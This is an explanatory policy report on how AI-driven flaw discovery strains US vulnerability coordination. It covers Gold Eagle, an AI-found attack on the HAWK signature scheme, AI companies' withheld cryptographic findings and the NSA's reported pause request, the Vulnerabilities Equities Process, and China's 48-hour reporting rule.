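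Several private groups had started similar work by the time Gold Eagle appeared. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. Stamos thought the private sector was doing well enough without the government. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, CISA describes Gold Eagle as an addition to these efforts, not a replacement. Lorenc hoped the various efforts would work together and expected to need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order.

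Most of the specialists saw one useful job for the government, which is to tell people about important patches and what to do if they can't install them. Unlike volunteer maintainers, intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into. The operator of an old water plant may also need advice on protecting a machine that nobody can patch. But Moussouris noted that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive depend on the particular organisation, so a single list from a central office can't be right for both a hospital and a bank.

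### Can a voluntary scheme work?

Participation matters more than it might seem. If two people find the same flaw, Gold Eagle can spot the duplicate only if both of them report to it. If each finder takes part with probability s, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is

s<sup>2</sup>

With half of the finders taking part, Gold Eagle catches a quarter of the duplicates. In the earlier example, it would remove 25 reports a week instead of 100, and 14,300 flaws would be waiting after a year instead of 10,400. (A few large finders probably account for many of the reports, so whether Anthropic and OpenAI take part matters much more than whether a hundred small firms do.)

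Legal risk may deter companies from submitting flaws to Gold Eagle. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. The concern is understandable because the Treasury manages Gold Eagle and also contains the office that supervises national banks. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, told GovCIO that the law should protect companies that report their own problems.

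The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability and regulatory action when they share certain information about threats and defences, according to Wiley. But the firm advises companies to check whether that protection covers what they do through Gold Eagle. A White House official told reporters that without the law, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

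The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate voted 90 to 6 in August to extend it, and the House agreed in September, but only until 11 December (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). The House had also put a much longer renewal into its defence bill (Bright Defense, *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, 2026). A company deciding in the autumn whether to join therefore had only a few months of guaranteed protection.

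Some critics think more government involvement would be worse. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse gives officials a view into companies' private algorithms and model weights. It favors the existing system, in which finders and maintainers follow shared norms. Maintainers already trust that system, and no single break-in exposes everything. But maintainers in that system asked Anthropic to slow down, so it needs more capacity too.

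A voluntary clearinghouse can probably coordinate reasonably well, especially in warning distributors and infrastructure operators, because they benefit from a warning at once. It has much less power over repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* describes its role as coordination, and it can't order a company to fix anything. Companies that sell insecure software often leave their customers to bear the losses from an attack, and volunteers who maintain software may not have time to fix it.

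To change those incentives, Moussouris suggests that governments consider making commercial vendors legally liable for insecure software, pay open-source maintainers, and require companies to spend part of their profits on the open-source code they use. Paying maintainers is probably quickest, since it doesn't need a new theory of liability. In the example, stopping the queue from growing would take two and a half times as much repair work.

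She also recommends recording repair rates and time to patch before a new programme starts, so that people can tell whether it helped. Gold Eagle is already running, but past CVE records and maintainers' patch histories could still provide a baseline. If the government publishes no results, companies will have little reason to join.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. CISA, which has the closest ties to infrastructure operators, had no visible part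 in it.

Like Gold Eagle, the force is supposed to bring the government together with AI companies and infrastructure operators. A single government contact could help a company that now has to deal with the Treasury, Commerce, CISA and the NSA. But the announcement added no staff to write or install patches, so it does little to reduce the backlog.

Intelligence officials could improve the ranking if they shared what they know about the flaws that foreign hackers are using. But having them lead the clearinghouse may make companies more reluctant to report flaws. The NSA already advises on the clearinghouse, and a company with an unpatched flaw may wonder whether the agency would exploit it instead of helping to fix it.

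## Disclosing or withholding flaws: the HAWK attack and the NSA's request to AI companies

In 2026, AI companies began telling the US government about flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The first important flaw to become public was in HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and it was easy to disclose because nobody depended on HAWK. By December, the companies were withholding weaknesses in cryptography that the internet uses, and the NSA had reportedly asked them to stop looking for more.

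### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature proves that a message or program came from whoever holds a secret key. Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but replacing these methods will take years, so NIST has approved some "post-quantum" replacements and is considering others. HAWK, one of the candidates, had reached the third round of NIST's selection process. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

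HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a secretly rotated version of a well-known grid, and an attacker has to work out the rotation. A symmetry is a way of moving the grid that puts every point where another point was. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry would give an attacker a shortcut, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid.

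Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model fees. Several agents read the published research and ran experiments. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The one researcher involved wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of their ideas.

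The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. A key has n bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so halving 128 bits cuts the work by far more than half, from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. If 1,000 computers each performed a billion steps a second, 2<sup>128</sup> steps would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years and 2<sup>64</sup> about seven months.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The designers could have restored HAWK's original strength by doubling the key size, but this would have removed much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that they withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

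Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it with working code on 28 July. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to patch and criminals had no one to attack. NIST also runs its competition in public so that people will find such weaknesses. During an earlier round, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

The result was easy to check, too, because anyone can make a HAWK key and see whether the code recovers it. Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Mythos Preview developed the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If a company keeps a result of that kind secret, few people can look for mistakes in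 it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is now choosing its new algorithms. A weakness found in a candidate algorithm does little more than embarrass its designers, but the same weakness found ten years later could affect billions of devices. Anthropic asked in July what researchers should do if a model found a practical attack on a system already in use.

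### The discoveries that stayed secret

A version of that problem arose within months. On 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's advisory, which described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat". Both descriptions can be right if today's methods are still safe but may not stay safe for as long as people had assumed.

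The New York Times then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026) gave a similar account for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, and wrote that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

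In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

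The statement defended this kind of research and announced no pause, but the companies may have paused anyway. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cited Reuters' sources, who said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had nearly stopped such work in November. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

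On 8 December, the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This denial may be narrower than it sounds, since the companies could pause one line of research without slowing AI as a whole.

Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it's still unclear which standards the weaknesses affect, or whether they break anything completely. The Financial Times' sources said that RSA-2048, which protects many websites and bank connections, was not compromised. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. His advice doesn't show that either method is broken, because post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace both anyway.

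### Should the companies stop looking?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. She does support telling the government first and delaying publication while people work out a remedy (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause might therefore let an opponent's researchers find the same weakness while American researchers aren't looking.

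Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. That is a reason to check the argument, but others without an encryption business have reached the same conclusion. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, published by a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reports similar objections from large companies and independent experts in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

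The NSA's request is easier to defend than these objections suggest, because a weakness in a cipher is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. Linux's developers fixed Copy Fail in nine days, but a weak cipher is built into browsers, bank cards, radios and satellites, and their owners all have to replace it. Replacing it also can't protect messages already recorded, and the NSA warns that opponents are collecting encrypted traffic to read later.

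The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the cipher, and z the years until an opponent can break it. The owner has a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose military messages must stay secret for 25 years, replacing the cipher takes five years, and the cipher is broken in ten. Then every recorded message from the past 15 years and the next five will become readable while it is still sensitive. Anything that shortens the time until the cipher is broken, including a theft from an AI company, exposes more messages.

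VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared such a theft by China. A company that finds an attack and keeps it secret has to protect its notes, its staff and the model for years, but spies have nothing to steal if the company never works out the attack. Defenders may also gain little from a more detailed attack on an old cipher, because they already know to switch to the new standards.

This last argument doesn't apply to the new standards. If a post-quantum method has a weakness, people need to find it before they install it widely. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers describing a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems. Research like this helps designers choose safer key sizes, and a pause that covered it would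 do more harm than one limited to RSA and elliptic curves.

A pause on attacking the old methods might be useful for a short time. If freely downloadable models are as far behind in cryptography as in cyberattacks, a pause would give about half a year before other people can search for attacks with a comparable model. Half a year would help Anthropic and OpenAI a lot, because they plan to replace their own cryptography by the middle of 2027, but it would hardly help the owner of a weapon with 20-year-old radios.

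### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government decides whether to disclose or withhold software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals, using a flaw that the NSA had kept secret.

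A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that has it recommends either telling the vendor or "restricting" the flaw, which means keeping it for government use. Other agencies have five business days to object. If specialists can't settle a disagreement, it goes to the Equities Review Board. The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including Defense (with the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and Treasury.

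The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose, the government should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

The charter gives four groups of criteria. The first concerns defense and includes how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second concerns the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The third covers the effect on American companies if people learn that the government knew about the flaw, and the fourth covers relations with other countries. The charter has no formula for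 weighing these criteria, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

Some sensitive operations are also exempt, as are flaws covered by an agreement with a foreign or private partner, such as a non-disclosure agreement. A classified annex contains the details. The agency keeps a list of exempt flaws and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn how many there are. Badly chosen settings and security features left out on purpose don't count as vulnerabilities.

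It's hard for outsiders to judge how the board uses this discretion. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. A trivial flaw counts as much toward that percentage as a way into every Windows computer. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of them had come up for review in earlier years, so agencies had presumably kept them for a while. The published figures didn't include the number of flaws the government was still keeping.

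### When a company's AI finds the flaw

The answer for AI companies depends on who finds the flaw and the terms on which they share it. The process applies as usual if an NSA employee finds a zero-day with a commercial model, or if the agency finds one with a new model it got early access to under Executive Order 14409.

If Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's product and privately tells the NSA before the vendor, the flaw arguably qualifies as well, since it is new to the government and unknown to the vendor. But if Anthropic shares the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, the partner exception could exempt it from the normal review. Commerce or Homeland Security might then be unable to argue for disclosure, even if Anthropic signed the agreement to prevent leaks. If Anthropic has already told the vendor, the board has nothing left to decide.

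The weaknesses reported in December are harder to classify. The charter mostly assumes that a vendor can write a patch, but no single vendor owns a cipher's mathematics. One clause deals with cryptographic functions that the NSA has certified or approved. An agency that finds a flaw in one must report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it to the process. The clause suggests that the charter was meant to cover cryptography, although it gives the main role to the agency with the most to gain from a broken cipher. There is no public sign of whether the government has put these weaknesses through the process.

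The VEP also binds only the government. A decision to restrict a flaw doesn't stop the company that found it from telling the vendor or publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they say they did so voluntarily.

The proposals that Reuters described would change this. They would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. A person with a clearance who reveals classified information can go to prison. So if the government classified the findings, the companies could lose the freedom to publish them, which they keep under the VEP.

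### The NSA as defender and codebreaker

The conflict between the NSA's two jobs is older than AI. In the 1970s, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the DES cipher against an attack that the public didn't yet know about. But DES ended up with a 56-bit key, and critics at the time thought a rich government could try every possible key. Decades later, the NSA promoted a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG. Anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents increased suspicions that the NSA had that number.

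The NSA therefore knows more than anyone else about how to protect cryptography, but its record makes people doubt its advice. It is also the secretariat of the VEP's board, so it distributes the submissions and keeps the records. The agency is only part of one department's representation on the board, but it probably finds more of the flaws than most other members and knows much more about their value.

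In December, the NSA mostly acted as a defender. It urged everyone to replace the old cryptography, which also warned the foreign governments whose messages it wants to read. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. But defending and spying conflict less here than usual, because even if all its targets switch to new ciphers next year, the NSA can still use a secret attack on messages it recorded earlier. It can therefore recommend the switch sincerely and still gain from keeping the attack secret.

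The reported pause has a similar problem. According to Faisal's summary, the NSA has been running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and guarding the results. If the companies stop and the NSA continues, the public loses researchers who might publish their findings, while the agency can still look for flaws. The companies can't easily refuse because the government, according to VandeHei, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and has rejected or pulled back several.

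Sending findings to another agency first would reduce the conflict. NIST could take this role because it writes the civilian standards and has no spying mission, but it would need more cryptographers and much better protection against theft. It would be simpler to send every such finding to NIST and the NSA at the same time and set a deadline for the Equities Review Board to decide whether to disclose it. An agency then couldn't keep a weakness secret indefinitely just by postponing the discussion.

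### How long a flaw stays secret

An agency that keeps a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it. If others find a share r of the secret flaws each year, the share still secret after t years is

(1 − r)<sup>t</sup>

The most quoted estimate of r comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

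| Flaws rediscovered each year | Still secret after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

The two studies probably found different rates because they observed different groups of people. RAND's exploits came from skilled specialists who may have preferred flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues counted reports about popular programs, where many people were looking for flaws to earn the same rewards. Neither study could count flaws that an enemy found and never revealed, so the true rates were probably higher.

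RAND's study is also less reassuring than its headline figure suggests. Ablon and Bogart found that about a quarter of the exploits didn't survive 18 months, while a steady loss of 5.7% a year would remove only about 8% in that time. They calculated the 5.7% differently, but both figures matter to anyone who plans to keep a flaw for three years.

All these data come from before AI models could search software at scale, so they aren't a forecast. There doesn't seem to be a comparable rate for 2026. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them doesn't give an annual rate. The table's 50% row is an assumption, but the rate is fairly clearly rising, because many people now run similar models on the same programs, and those models probably notice many of the same flaws.

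Two companies could produce a better estimate by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 1,000 flaws in a program during a year, the other finds 800, and 200 are on both lists. The second company has then rediscovered 20% of the first one's flaws. If the searches were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find, the program would contain about

1,000 × 800 / 200 = 4,000 flaws

In practice, both companies will find the easy flaws first, so the true total would be higher. Gold Eagle already removes duplicate reports, and its administrators could publish the size of the overlap without revealing any individual flaw.

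Mathematics offers too few cases to calculate how often others independently rediscover a secret finding. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, secretly worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and three academics published it about four years later. By 1974, IBM knew about the attack that DES was designed to resist, but outsiders published it only around 1990. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other. Their statement doesn't make clear whether they found exactly the same ones, but if they did, this secret lasted a very short time.

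A higher rediscovery rate can reverse the decision to keep a flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw produces intelligence worth $50 million a year, and that an attack by someone who rediscovers it would cost the country $500 million. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such an attack is below

50 / 500 = 10%

If every rediscovery leads to an attack, RAND's rate gives an expected loss of $28.5 million a year, so the agency should keep the flaw secret. At a 50% rediscovery rate, the expected loss is $250 million, so it should disclose. The agency should also count the risk of theft. The NSA reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before someone stole and published the exploit, which North Korean hackers then used.

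AI also lowers the value of keeping any one software flaw secret, because an agency that can find a new one for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars loses less by disclosing it. Both changes favor disclosure, so agencies should disclose ordinary flaws much more often than in 2017. A yearly review is also too slow, because at a rediscovery rate of 50%, half of the flaws would no longer be secret by the first review.

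A practical attack on a widely used cipher is different because the agency couldn't easily find another like it, and the attack might open decades of recorded messages. It would also be extremely harmful in an opponent's hands. The best compromise seems to be telling people quickly to change ciphers while withholding the details of the attack, which is roughly what the government and the companies did in December. But the warning has to be specific enough to act on, because operators who don't know which cryptographic methods are weak can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

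### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have required companies that provide network products in China to report the products' flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers must go through the authorities to publish a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

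Two days is usually too short to write a patch. If the rule had applied to Copy Fail, the ministry could have known about it for a week before Linux's developers fixed it. The rule also affects foreign researchers who find flaws. If Anthropic tells a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its router, the manufacturer has to pass the report on to the ministry.

A government could use such reports purely for defence, for example to warn power companies. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares them with other bodies, including ones connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The paper showed that spies could get the information, but not that they had used a particular flaw reported under the rule.

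Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that this "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but the hackers' growing skill and other factors could also have contributed to the rise. The clearest known example of the state using a researcher's discovery is older than the rule. At a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018, a researcher demonstrated a way to take over an iPhone. MIT Technology Review later reported that Chinese intelligence had used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched it in January 2019.

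In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer privately told the maintainers of Log4j, a program used in a huge number of servers, about an extremely dangerous flaw. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, but China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because it hadn't heard about the flaw promptly. Alibaba didn't make Log4j, so the duty on product makers to report flaws didn't obviously apply. Companies that saw this will probably tell the ministry early even when the law doesn't clearly require it.

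On the evidence, the Chinese rule is a likely source of flaws for espionage, though how often this happens is unproven. The rule has already made some foreign companies more careful. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving sample exploit code to partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those partners use such code to protect their customers, so the rule may have made Chinese users less safe.

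The NSA's reported proposal for a first look is uncomfortably similar to China's rule, since a spy agency would learn about a weakness before most of the people who need protection from it. It is narrower, because it concerns only cryptography while China's rule covers every flaw in every product, and it was still only a proposal in early December. The United States also has a review board that can overrule the NSA, and China's published rule provides no such check on its own spy agencies. But a confidentiality agreement could keep the findings from reaching the board.
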